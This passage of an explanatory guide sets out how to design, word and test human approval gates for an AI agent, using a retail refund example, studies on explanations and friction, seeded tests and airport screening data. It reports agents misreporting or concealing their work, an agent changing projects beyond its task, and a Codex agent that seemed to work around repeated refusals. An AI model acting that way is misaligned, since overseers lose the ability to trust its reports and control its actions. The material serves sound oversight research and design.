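| Undoing it | Staff can cancel the payment until midnight tonight. After that, only the customer can return the money. |
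| What the customer asked for | "One of the coats has a torn sleeve. Could you refund it, please?" (photograph shown alongside) |
| Facts that could show a mistake | One coat cost £140. The warehouse has received none of the ten back. |
| If you refuse | No money moves. The agent tells the customer that staff are checking her request, and she can still get a refund. |
| The agent's account | The order arrived damaged and the customer wants a refund. |

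The poor request opens with a tool name and an amount without a currency. The better one opens with what will happen, and "all ten coats" lets the reviewer compare the amount with the photograph. The first line matters a lot because some people read little else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

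The poor request lacks the second and third parts. The second part includes earlier refunds because this payment might repeat one of them. For a bulk email, this part would give the number of recipients. The third part gives the deadline for undoing the payment. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be rolled back, since the practitioners they studied considered reversibility as well as the type of action.

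The poor request replaces the customer's "one of the coats" with "the order", and a reviewer who hasn't read the customer's email can't detect the agent's mistake. About two-thirds of Salerno's respondents (67.3%) said they are less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task. They could usually judge the fit because they had set the task themselves, whereas the retailer's reviewer needs to see the task on the screen. An agent's access rights don't show whether an action fits the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

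The poor request contains only facts in favour of the refund. The better one includes the price of one coat and the warehouse record, which suggest that £1,400 may be wrong. The designer decides in advance which facts to require for each type of action, so the agent can't leave them out. The poor request also doesn't explain what happens if the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who thinks a refusal would leave the customer with nothing may approve the refund out of kindness.

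Finally, the better request puts the agent's account last and drops its recommendation. Clear and neutral wording doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, included the data, recipient or amount involved, and didn't recommend approval. Of the 34 people who decided every action, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that had nothing to do with the assigned tasks, and another 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan didn't compare prompts with and without a reminder of the assigned task, so it isn't clear how much a reminder would have helped.

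### Fitting the text to the time

A request also has to be short enough to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies covering 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between about 175 and 300.

The retailer allows two minutes for a class C request. If the reviewer spends one minute reading and the other checking the facts and deciding, the request can be about 240 words long, or about 175 for a slower reader. The lower figure is safer to design for. A class D request gets six minutes, so a reviewer who spends two of them reading can read 350 to 475 words.

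The better refund request has about 130 words, including its labels, and takes about half a minute to read. The poor one has about 40 words. The better request takes about 20 seconds longer to read but may save the retailer £1,260.

Brysbaert's estimate is for ordinary prose. A reviewer who compares order numbers or works through a command will read more slowly, so the retailer should treat these limits as maximums and time its own reviewers. It can use the same arithmetic to find decisions made too quickly to have been careful. A supervisor who has 18 seconds for a request can read about 70 words, with no time left to check anything.

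Sometimes the necessary evidence doesn't fit. The retailer then has three options:

- Split the decision. If the agent proposes to close an account for fraud and erase its data, one request can ask whether the evidence supports the suspicion and another whether the law requires the firm to keep the records. Each part may look acceptable when the whole isn't, so the last request should describe the full effect.
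- Add time. The retailer's reviewer has only ten spare minutes in a 150-minute day, and five extra minutes for each of the two daily exports would use them all.
- Use a specialist. Someone who handles data-protection cases every week needs less background, so the same decision takes fewer words.

The designer can shorten the agent's reasoning, the policy text and the customer's history, but must keep any fact that could turn an approval into a refusal, however long the request becomes. If no reviewer has time to consider such a fact, the retailer should hold the action.

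### The agent's account and the retailer's records

A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as the authority on a certain kind of fact, such as the payment system for payments. The gate's software should look up the amount, the card, earlier refunds and returned goods directly in these systems. If it copies them from the agent's message instead, all the facts the reviewer sees come from one source, the agent.

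*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how agents misreport their work. Agents sometimes use real tools with the wrong details or misstate the results, and some of their reports conceal failures. Practitioners seem aware of the problem, since 62.6% of Salerno's survey respondents expressed doubt about what agents claimed to be doing. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have changed something but doesn't show the change.

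The screen should therefore separate the agent's account from the records, and give the source and time of each record. If the two conflict, the screen should show this near the top. It should still include the agent's account, because the reviewer needs it to see what the agent is trying to do. In the refund request, the reviewer can easily find the misreading when the agent's phrase "the order arrived damaged" appears next to the customer's "one of the coats".

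Records can also be wrong. A courier may scan a parcel as delivered when it is still in the van. The agent may also have written some of the records itself. The retailer's agent adds about 50 internal notes a day. If the software later displays a note such as "customer confirmed that all ten coats are damaged" as a customer record, the reviewer may mistake a repeat of the agent's account for independent evidence. The software should mark every entry the agent wrote.

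### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. The customer did request a refund, and the order was within the returns period. The poor request's main fault is that it leaves out the word "one", an omission the reviewer can't detect by checking the facts she has.

Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of the agents' actions. They also warn that training could make the summaries worse. If developers reward an agent whenever a reviewer approves its request, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

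Other ways of presenting an action depend less on the agent's choice of words:

| Form | When it helps | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: the old and new versions side by side | Edits to text, prices or settings | A small change has a large effect somewhere else |
| Preview: the result as the recipient will see it | Emails and web pages | The preview uses invented data and hides a fault in the real data |
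| Dry run: the software works out the effect without carrying it out | Bulk changes and deletions | The data changes before the real run, or the effect occurs in another firm's system |
| Link to the raw evidence | The reviewer already has a doubt | Nobody opens the link |

A dry run is particularly useful when a reviewer can predict roughly what it should find. If she expects an agent to delete about 40 old tickets and the dry run matches 41,000, she can tell something is wrong without understanding the command. The retailer's preview of a bulk email should show the actual number of recipients and a few finished messages, including one to a customer whose record has no first name.

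A decisive fact should appear in the request itself rather than behind a link. In Salerno's survey, 42.1% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they sometimes skip or cut short reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. But 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. These answers are compatible, because a full log helps people investigate a mistake but is a burden when they are deciding a request. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find. A link should therefore open the sentence in the customer's email that mentions the torn sleeve, rather than the top of a long thread.

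### When an explanation helps

Developers often add an explanation in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 recruits. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system that was about as accurate as they were advised them. Some saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

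On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. No form of explanation significantly raised accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when it was wrong, because people became more willing to accept it either way.

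The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people working alone judged correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. A reviewer who doubts the AI also needs a way to work out the right answer. For the refund request, she can count the coats in the photograph and multiply by £140.

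Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such mixed results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces acceptance of wrong answers only if it makes checking much easier. Checking a written argument about a law question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question, so many people accept the answer they are given.

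They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line didn't measurably reduce how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, because following a line is far easier than solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares. Writing the same route out as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation, since participants had to trace it themselves.

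Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the error easy to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, and the study was exploratory, so the true rate of wrong acceptances may well be above zero. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. People check more when a correct answer is worth more to them, which is another reason not to pay reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

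A maze has one correct exit, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Many approval requests are less clear, but the same comparison of effort applies. To check the sentence "the order arrived damaged", the retailer's reviewer has to open the email, the photograph and the order, which amounts to handling the whole case. She can check £1,400 against the price of one coat in a few seconds.

The software could mark such a mismatch, as the blue line did. But if it can confirm that a refund is wrong, it should block the refund instead of taking up a reviewer's time. A mark is most useful for a conflict that the software can detect but can't settle. Here it can calculate that the refund is ten times the price of one coat, but it can't determine whether the other nine coats are torn.

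Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion but tests it less directly. Spatola argues that people may still defer to a system if its explanation is cumbersome or takes too long to verify on the spot. Mitchell and colleagues add that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor the reviewer before she has formed her own view. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on agents' requests, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they had evidence they could check themselves, but they took longer to decide.

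### Making the reviewer think first

Good evidence does little for a reviewer who has already accepted the agent's answer, so some designers add a step that makes the reviewer think before approving. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of step in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

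In the versions with friction, people either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

| Result | Suggestion shown at once | With friction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose the ingredient it suggested | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
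| AI wrong: person chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: ingredient and replacement both right | 35% | 33% | 17% |

When the AI was wrong, friction recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice. It reduced wrong acceptance on the choice of ingredient. On the complete decision, including the replacement, people wrongly accepted the advice 26% of the time with friction and 30% without, a difference that chance could explain. Friction didn't improve overall accuracy, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made people less willing to follow correct suggestions.

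That trade-off could suit class D, where approving a bad action may cost £5,000 and wrongly refusing a good one usually costs far less. It suits class C much less. The experiment took only about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether friction still works after a month of daily use. People get used to warnings and may get used to this friction too.

Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that picks the design its reviewers like best may pick a weak one. With friction, the share of people who got the complete decision right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought. The rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, wasn't statistically significant.

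Unlike a locked "allow" button, the 30-second wait in this experiment let Buçinca's participants form their own answer, because they could see the picture but not yet the suggestion. If the retailer delays anything, it should delay the agent's proposal and show the evidence first.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several kinds of friction for agents. Reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and could choose whether to see its output. At high-stakes moments, the software would display questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Before a consequential step, it would require explicit verification and might offer alternatives to the agent's proposal. Their position paper doesn't test any of these measures, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

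For a refund, the reviewer could easily record her own decision before seeing the agent's. She looks at the email, the photograph and the order, and enters the amount she would refund. The software then shows the agent's £1,400 next to her £140. If this took an extra minute for each of the nine large refunds, it would add nine minutes a day, which just fits the retailer's schedule. A 30-second wait on all 30 held requests would add 15 minutes and push the work past the 150 minutes available. Deciding first is less useful for an account deletion, because the question "should we delete this account?" already reveals the proposal.

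The evidence for making reviewers state a reason is weaker, since Buçinca and colleagues didn't test it. A written reason leaves a useful record, but someone who approves by reflex can also type "looks fine". The retailer could ask the reviewer to name the fact that decided the case and then check a few of those reasons against the evidence. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, the 18 class D requests would add nine minutes a day, so the retailer would need more reviewing time to use both measures.

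The simplest option is to hide the agent's account until the reviewer clicks to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three kinds of friction, so there is little reason to start with a more complicated one.

### Six answers instead of two

A reviewer who sees that one coat is torn has no good answer if the only buttons are "approve" and "deny". Approving overpays the customer by £1,260, and denying leaves her without the £140 she is owed. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more about the patterns they had found. Several of their findings suggest offering reviewers more answers.

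| Answer | What the software does | The £1,400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Carries out exactly this action, after which the approval ends | Pays £1,400, if it turns out that all ten coats are torn |
| Amend | Changes a detail, checks the new action and carries it out | Pays £140 for one coat |
| Ask for evidence | Holds the action until a specific fact arrives | Asks the owner about the other nine coats |
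| Refuse this action | Blocks it and lets the agent propose something else | Blocks £1,400, and the agent may propose £140 |
| Refuse this approach | Blocks every way of reaching the same effect in this task | Blocks refunds, vouchers and credit on this order until a person lifts the block |
| Pass to someone else | Sends the request and its evidence to a suitable colleague | Sends it to the fraud team if the same photograph appeared in an earlier claim |

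For the cleaning firm, the right answer is to amend. An amended action is a new one, so the software has to classify it again, update the running total and show the final version before it pays. A reviewer should be free to make an action smaller, for instance by lowering an amount or removing a recipient. If she wants to raise a refund from £140 to £1,400, she is in effect proposing a payment, so someone else should approve it.

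Letting reviewers ask for evidence gives them an alternative to guessing. One of Salerno's interviewees responds to deletion requests by asking the agent why it wants to delete the file. The question is sensible, but the agent's reply only adds to its own account. The software should get the missing fact from a record or the customer where it can. Meanwhile, the request should leave the reviewer's queue so the wait doesn't count against her.

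The two kinds of refusal address a problem the same interviewee had while debugging with Codex. After the interviewee had refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. It seemed to have found a way around the refusals, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected them. Users often want an agent to look for another way, so the agent can't tell from a refusal whether the user objects to the method or the goal. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password.

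As with any gate, the software has to block a refused approach in every tool that could produce the same effect. But the block can easily be too wide. A ban on all payments for the order, for example, would also stop the £140 refund. The reviewer should therefore see what her refusal covers before she confirms it, and the block should end when the task does.

Passing a request to someone else should be as acceptable as deciding it, or reviewers will guess at cases they don't understand. Sometimes the reviewer is the right person to carry out the action by hand. Two of Salerno's interviewees said they would prefer to do certain risky things themselves, such as changing system settings or deleting files. The retailer's reviewer could make an unusual refund directly in the payment system, under the same limits as other staff.

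None of the six answers should be preselected, and pressing the return key shouldn't approve anything. Allowing and refusing should take the same number of clicks.

Salerno's study can't establish that six answers work better than two. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and they reported their own habits. They were also software practitioners, who may want finer controls than a customer-service employee does. Only 56.1% of those asked wanted finer control over permissions or resources. The retailer should track which buttons its reviewers use and remove any that only cause confusion.

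### Why repeated approval should not become a rule

A run of approvals is weak evidence that the reviewer wants the system to learn from her answers and stop asking. Even if she has approved 50 small refunds in a row, she may still want to be asked about the next one, and she may not have read the requests.

A run of approvals has the same weakness as an approval rate. If 1 small refund in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve every refund in about 60% of runs of 50 (0.99^50 = 0.605), because those runs contain no bad refunds. Even if the reviewer carefully examined 50 refunds and all were correct, the true share of bad refunds could be nearly 6%.

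Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing. A system that treats repeated approval as a preference would remove the gate first where reviewers had paid the least attention.

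The reviewer also has to know when she is making a rule rather than approving a single action. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and Codex already distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. The retailer could go further and remove the longer-lasting option from the request, since a reviewer with a queue has an obvious reason to click anything that shortens it.

Software can still look for patterns and suggest a rule, as Yan proposes. The suggestion should go to the person who owns the consequence classes, at a quiet time, and include the rule's exact limits, its expiry date and the past requests it would have covered. For example, the software might suggest allowing refunds of up to £30 to the original card for the next three months, once the warehouse has received the item. If the rule would have covered 200 requests last month and reviewers refused 4 of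 them, the owner should read those 4 before deciding. She should also read a sample of the other 196, in case reviewers approved some without looking.

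## Testing whether the gate works

The retailer has so far assumed that its reviewer stops half of the bad requests she sees. To test this, it has to give her requests whose right answer somebody already knows, first in a trial before launch and then mixed into her ordinary work.

### A trial on past cases

For past cases, Reid and colleagues suggest working out the right answers with plenty of time and resources, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. At the retailer, two experienced employees could separately decide each old request, with all the records and no time limit, and a third could settle disagreements. If the three still can't agree, the refund policy is probably unclear, and the retailer should fix it and leave the case out of the score.

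The reviewer then decides the same cases on the real screen, with 2 minutes for a class C request and 6 for class D. The screen must not show anything that staff learned later, such as the customer's complaint about the refund. The retailer also has to define in advance what counts as a "stop". A reviewer who amends the £1,400 coat refund to £140, or asks about the other nine coats, has stopped the bad payment just as well as one who refuses it.

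Old cases contain only errors somebody noticed, so the retailer should add deliberate errors to the test. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends including proposals that are prohibited or ambiguous in scope, and measuring correct refusals, decision time and workload.

The share of bad requests is harder to make realistic. On the earlier assumptions, about 1.8% of the 30 requests the retailer holds each day are bad. People miss a larger share of bad cases when bad cases are rare, so a trial in which half the requests are bad would make the gate look better than it is. But a realistic trial has to be large. Even if 3% of the requests are bad, the retailer needs 1,000 cases to include 30 bad ones. Reviewing them at an average of 4.4 minutes each would take 73 hours and cost £2,200 at £30 an hour.

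A cheaper first trial could use 150 cases, 30 of them bad, and would take 11 hours and cost £330. If reviewers miss many errors even when one request in five is bad, the retailer can fix the screen before it pays for the larger trial. The larger trial is still worth running before launch, partly because it also measures false rejections. If reviewers refuse 29 of the 970 acceptable requests, the underlying false rejection rate is probably between 2% and 4%.

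Testing has to continue once the gate is in use, because no trial can cover everything the agent may do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance.

### Seeded tests, step by step

A seeded test is a known bad request that the retailer places among real ones, with execution blocked. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose such tests for banks, as part of a draft standard from the non-profit MLCommons. The retailer could run them like this:

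1. Choose plausible errors from each class. Past mistakes and near misses are the best source. A class C test might be an email that gives a customer the wrong delivery date, and a class D test might be an export of all customer records when a colleague asked for one region. Wrong labels can go into the class B samples. Class E never reaches the reviewer, so an engineer checks that the software refuses it.
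2. Block execution. Each test carries a hidden mark that the software refuses to execute, and credentials that don't work in the live systems. Before the first real test, an engineer approves a few and confirms that no money moves, no customer gets an email and no running total changes.
3. Mix the tests into ordinary work, at random times and in the same layout as real requests.
4. Record the answer, the decision time, the evidence the reviewer opened, how far into the session she was and how long the queue was.
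5. Tell the reviewer afterwards that it was a test, whether or not she stopped it, and show her the fact that revealed the error.
6. If she missed it, look for a fault in the design before blaming her.

The number of tests a day should vary. If there is always exactly one, the reviewer can relax once she learns she has had it. If the number is random and averages one, about 37% of days have no test and 26% have two or more.

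A test measures only the parts of the system it passes through. A bad class C request placed directly in the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer, while one that enters before the automated check tests both. If the check flags 90% of bad actions for review and the reviewer stops half of those, together they stop only 45%.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar combined measure for companies that use agents in their own AI research. The measure is the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They report that outsiders have tested the monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers doesn't fill that gap, because the testers answered permission prompts during a coding task.

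Step 6 matters because a reviewer can miss a test for many reasons. If she approves the £1,400 refund, the retailer should check, in order, whether her screen showed the price of one coat, how many requests were waiting, and whether the backup reviewer misses the same error. If both reviewers miss it, the screen or the time limit is a more likely cause than carelessness.

### Consent and trust

Reviewers should know from the start that some requests are tests, what the software records and who sees the results. Knowing this doesn't ruin the measurement as long as they can't tell which requests are tests. Secret testing is riskier because a reviewer who discovers it may stop trusting her employer and start dismissing strange but real requests as tests.

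Hsu and colleagues write that seeded testing needs labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse, but they don't specify them. The retailer could start by keeping individual results out of decisions on pay and discipline. If a missed test costs a reviewer money, her safest course is to refuse anything unusual, and customers who are owed refunds will wait longer for them.

When the reviewer is the agent's own user, she must explicitly agree to the tests. Otherwise, a developer who sees a fake request to delete her project may reasonably conclude that her agent is broken.

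Even with good safeguards, seeded tests probably overstate how well human reviewers do in ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

### What airports have learned

Airports have long used a seeded test called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows her whether the software inserted it.

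Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether scores from these tests reliably distinguish better officers from worse ones, and whether they predict who will find real items. They analysed 1,199,838 tests of 728 officers at a European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The system put false items into about 2.9% of cabin bags, and the officers knew that it monitored their detection.

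To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each officer's tests into two random halves and compared the scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per officer, depending on the half-year.

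For the second question, they used nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of the items. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But officers detected a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so the false-image scores overstated how well they detected real items. They also cite earlier work by Mitroff and colleagues, who found a moderate link between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

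Detection of the false images rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. Some images were also easy to recognise as false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had officers rate a representative sample of images, and 24% showed visible artifacts. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends a large library of items that represent what officers have to find.

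The retailer can copy most of the method. One test a day among 30 real requests is 3.2%, close to the airport's share. The retailer also needs to keep adding new errors to its collection and to check whether reviewers can recognise tests. A test request may stand out because the customer has no earlier orders, or because the error is cruder than any the agent makes. Every month or so, the retailer could ask the reviewer to look back over the requests she has just decided and guess which were tests, before anyone tells her. If she does much better than chance, the tests need to look more like real requests.

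The retailer can also run covert tests, in which an employee poses as a customer and sends a photograph of a different coat. These test the agent, the automated check, the screen and the reviewer together. Buser and colleagues warn that false images shouldn't replace covert tests, partly because officers who see threats only in tests may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false item. The reviewer should therefore also hear about the real errors she stops.

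The airport's detection rates don't apply to the retailer's reviewer, who compares facts from several records, while an airport officer looks for an object in an image. The reviewer would also have fewer tests, about 125 in half a year compared with about 345 for an officer at that airport.

More frequent tests would give results sooner but would change the job they are meant to measure. One test a day raises the share of bad requests from 1.8% to about 5%. This may help the reviewer stay alert, but the measured detection rate then applies only while the tests continue. With ten tests a day, about a quarter of her requests would be bad, and a high detection rate would be weak evidence of how well she reviews on a normal day.

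One test a day also adds about 4.4 minutes of reviewing. By the earlier queueing formula, this would raise the long-run average wait from 58 to about 106 minutes if the reviewer has 150 minutes a day for reviews, but by only about a minute if she has 200.

### What 24 out of 30 can show

After 30 working days at an average of one test a day, suppose the reviewer has stopped 24 of 30. Her measured detection rate is 80%, but luck could easily have moved the result up or down. A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson method suits small samples:

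interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.8), n is the number of tests (30) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.864 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128, or about 63% to 90%.

The total can also hide differences between classes. If the retailer spreads its tests in proportion to real requests, 12 of the 30 are in class C and 18 in class D, including 2 exports. The results might look like this:

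| Tests | Stopped | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Class C | 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |
| Class D | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44% to 84% |
| Exports only | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% to 100% |
| Ten times as many tests, all classes | 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

The retailer should judge these results against a minimum detection rate that it set before seeing them. On the earlier assumptions, class D actions would cost the retailer an average of £900 a day without a gate (18 × 1% × £5,000). If it can accept a loss of £360 a day, it needs a detection rate of at least 60%. The combined result passes because the lower end of its interval is above 60%, but the result for class D, where the large losses are, doesn't pass yet.

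At this pace, 30 tests of exports alone would take 450 working days, or nearly two years. To get an answer sooner, the retailer can pool exports with other actions that need the same kind of checking, such as bulk emails, where the reviewer also compares a list of customers with an instruction. The pooled rate is misleading if exports are harder to check. Or the retailer can simulate the work in a separate session with 30 bad exports among 120 good ones, which takes 15 hours at 6 minutes each. The reviewer will know that it is a test and will see far more bad exports than usual. A poor score is therefore strong evidence against the gate, but a good score shows only that she can spot these errors when she expects them.

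Thirty tests are also too few to detect a moderate decline. If the reviewer stops 18 of the next 30, her rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but chance could still explain the difference. The retailer should investigate the decline without treating it as proven.

Comparing two reviewers needs even more tests. The airport study found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability changes with the number of tests:

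new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the known reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. In the first half-year, 93 tests gave a reliability of 0.7. With 30 tests, k is 0.32 and reliability falls to about 0.43, so more than half of the variation in scores would be luck. The retailer's reviewers may differ from one another more than airport officers do, which would make the scores more reliable. Until the retailer knows whether they do, it shouldn't rank people on a month or two of tests.

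### Other measures and how each can mislead

Seeded tests arrive slowly, so the retailer also needs measures from every working day. Hsu and colleagues list the evidence that a person really approves an agent's actions:

- how long approvals take
- how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal
- whether the request shows the specific resource affected and the consequence
- how good a sample of the reviews is
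- how many seeded errors reviewers detect

If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when unsure, regardless of its settings. They admit that nobody has validated the thresholds for this. They also raise the open question of whether seeded tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. IMDA advises regular audits of human oversight, and in version 1.5 it added override rates and response times to its recommended measures.

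| Measure | Definition | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Time from opening a request to answering it | It falls when a reviewer learns the work as well as when she stops reading |
| Queue age | How long the oldest request has waited | Hurried approvals keep it low |
| Rejection rate | Share of requests the reviewer refuses | It rises when the agent gets worse, even if the reviewer hasn't changed |
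| Edit rate | Share of requests she amends | Corrections to wording can hide a failure to correct amounts |
| False rejection rate | Share of acceptable requests she stops | It is zero if she approves everything |
| Agreement | Share of requests on which two reviewers give the same answer | Two people who approve everything agree perfectly |
| Harm found after approval | Approved actions that later prove bad | It depends on who notices, and when |

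Two reviewers can agree on most requests by chance. If each approves a random 97% of requests without reading them, they still agree on about 94% (0.97² + 0.03²). A test of agreement should therefore include many difficult cases or use a statistic, such as kappa, that corrects for chance.

False rejections need their own tests, because seeded errors can't reveal them. The airport study couldn't measure false alarms properly either, because the system counted only how many ordinary bags officers stopped, and many of those broke a rule on liquids or electronics. The retailer can have a second person use full records to recheck a sample of refusals. It can also seed a few requests that look odd but are correct, such as a refund for ten coats that are all torn.

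The gate exists to prevent harm from approved actions, but counting cases of harm is a poor test of the gate when the numbers are small. If 1% of class D actions are bad and the reviewer stops half of them, she approves an average of 1.8 bad actions in 20 working days. She would still approve none in about one such period in six, so a month with no reported harm is weak evidence that the gate works.

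The measures are more useful together. If the average time for a class D decision falls from 6 minutes to 3 and seeded detection stays at 80%, the reviewer has probably learned to find the deciding fact faster. If detection falls as well, she is probably rushing.

### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss the same error from the first day | The screen lacks the deciding fact | Add the fact from a system of record |
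| Detection falls late in a session | Fatigue or habituation | Shorten sessions or send fewer requests |
| Detection falls when the queue is long | Reviewers are hurrying | Slow the agent, or add reviewing time |
| One reviewer misses errors that a specialist catches | Missing knowledge | Train her, or send those requests to the specialist |
| Reviewers pass the tests, but real errors still get through | Tests are recognisable or too easy | Replace them and run covert tests |
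| False rejections rise after testing begins | Fear of blame | Remove penalties and show reviewers the good requests they stopped |
| Reviewers keep amending the same detail | A repeated fault in the agent | Fix the agent or its tool |
| Two careful reviewers often disagree | An unclear policy | Rewrite the policy with examples |
| The refused effect happens anyway | Another route to the same effect | Block the effect in every tool |

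The causes are hypotheses, so the retailer should test a repair before relying on it. For the first row, it could run a trial on past cases, show half of its reviewers the missing fact, and compare the two groups' detection rates. If the fact makes no difference, the cause is something else.

The automated check can also get worse. In that case, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests options such as recalibrating it, narrowing what the agent may do, adding a fixed rule or increasing human review. For the retailer, a fixed rule is often the best option because it takes none of the reviewer's time.

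### When to change or remove a gate

Actions are classed only by their consequences, so a long run of correct refunds can't move refunds to a lower class. It can justify a lighter control within the same class, provided someone has checked the refunds carefully rather than just counted approvals.

Suppose five of the retailer's nine large refunds a day are between £200 and £500, and a wrong one costs £300 on average. A review costs £3 and stops 80% of bad refunds. Ignoring waits and false rejections, the gate pays for itself only if more than 1.25% of these refunds are bad (3 ÷ (300 × 0.8)). If employees check 240 of them with full records, which takes 48 working days, and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1.25% (roughly 3 ÷ 240). The retailer could then hand these refunds to automated review and keep checking a sample. If the employees find even one error, the rate could be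 as high as 2% and the gate should stay.

Exports and account deletions are an exception because they could cause catastrophic losses. The retailer should remove those gates only if it makes the actions much less harmful or stops letting the agent perform them.

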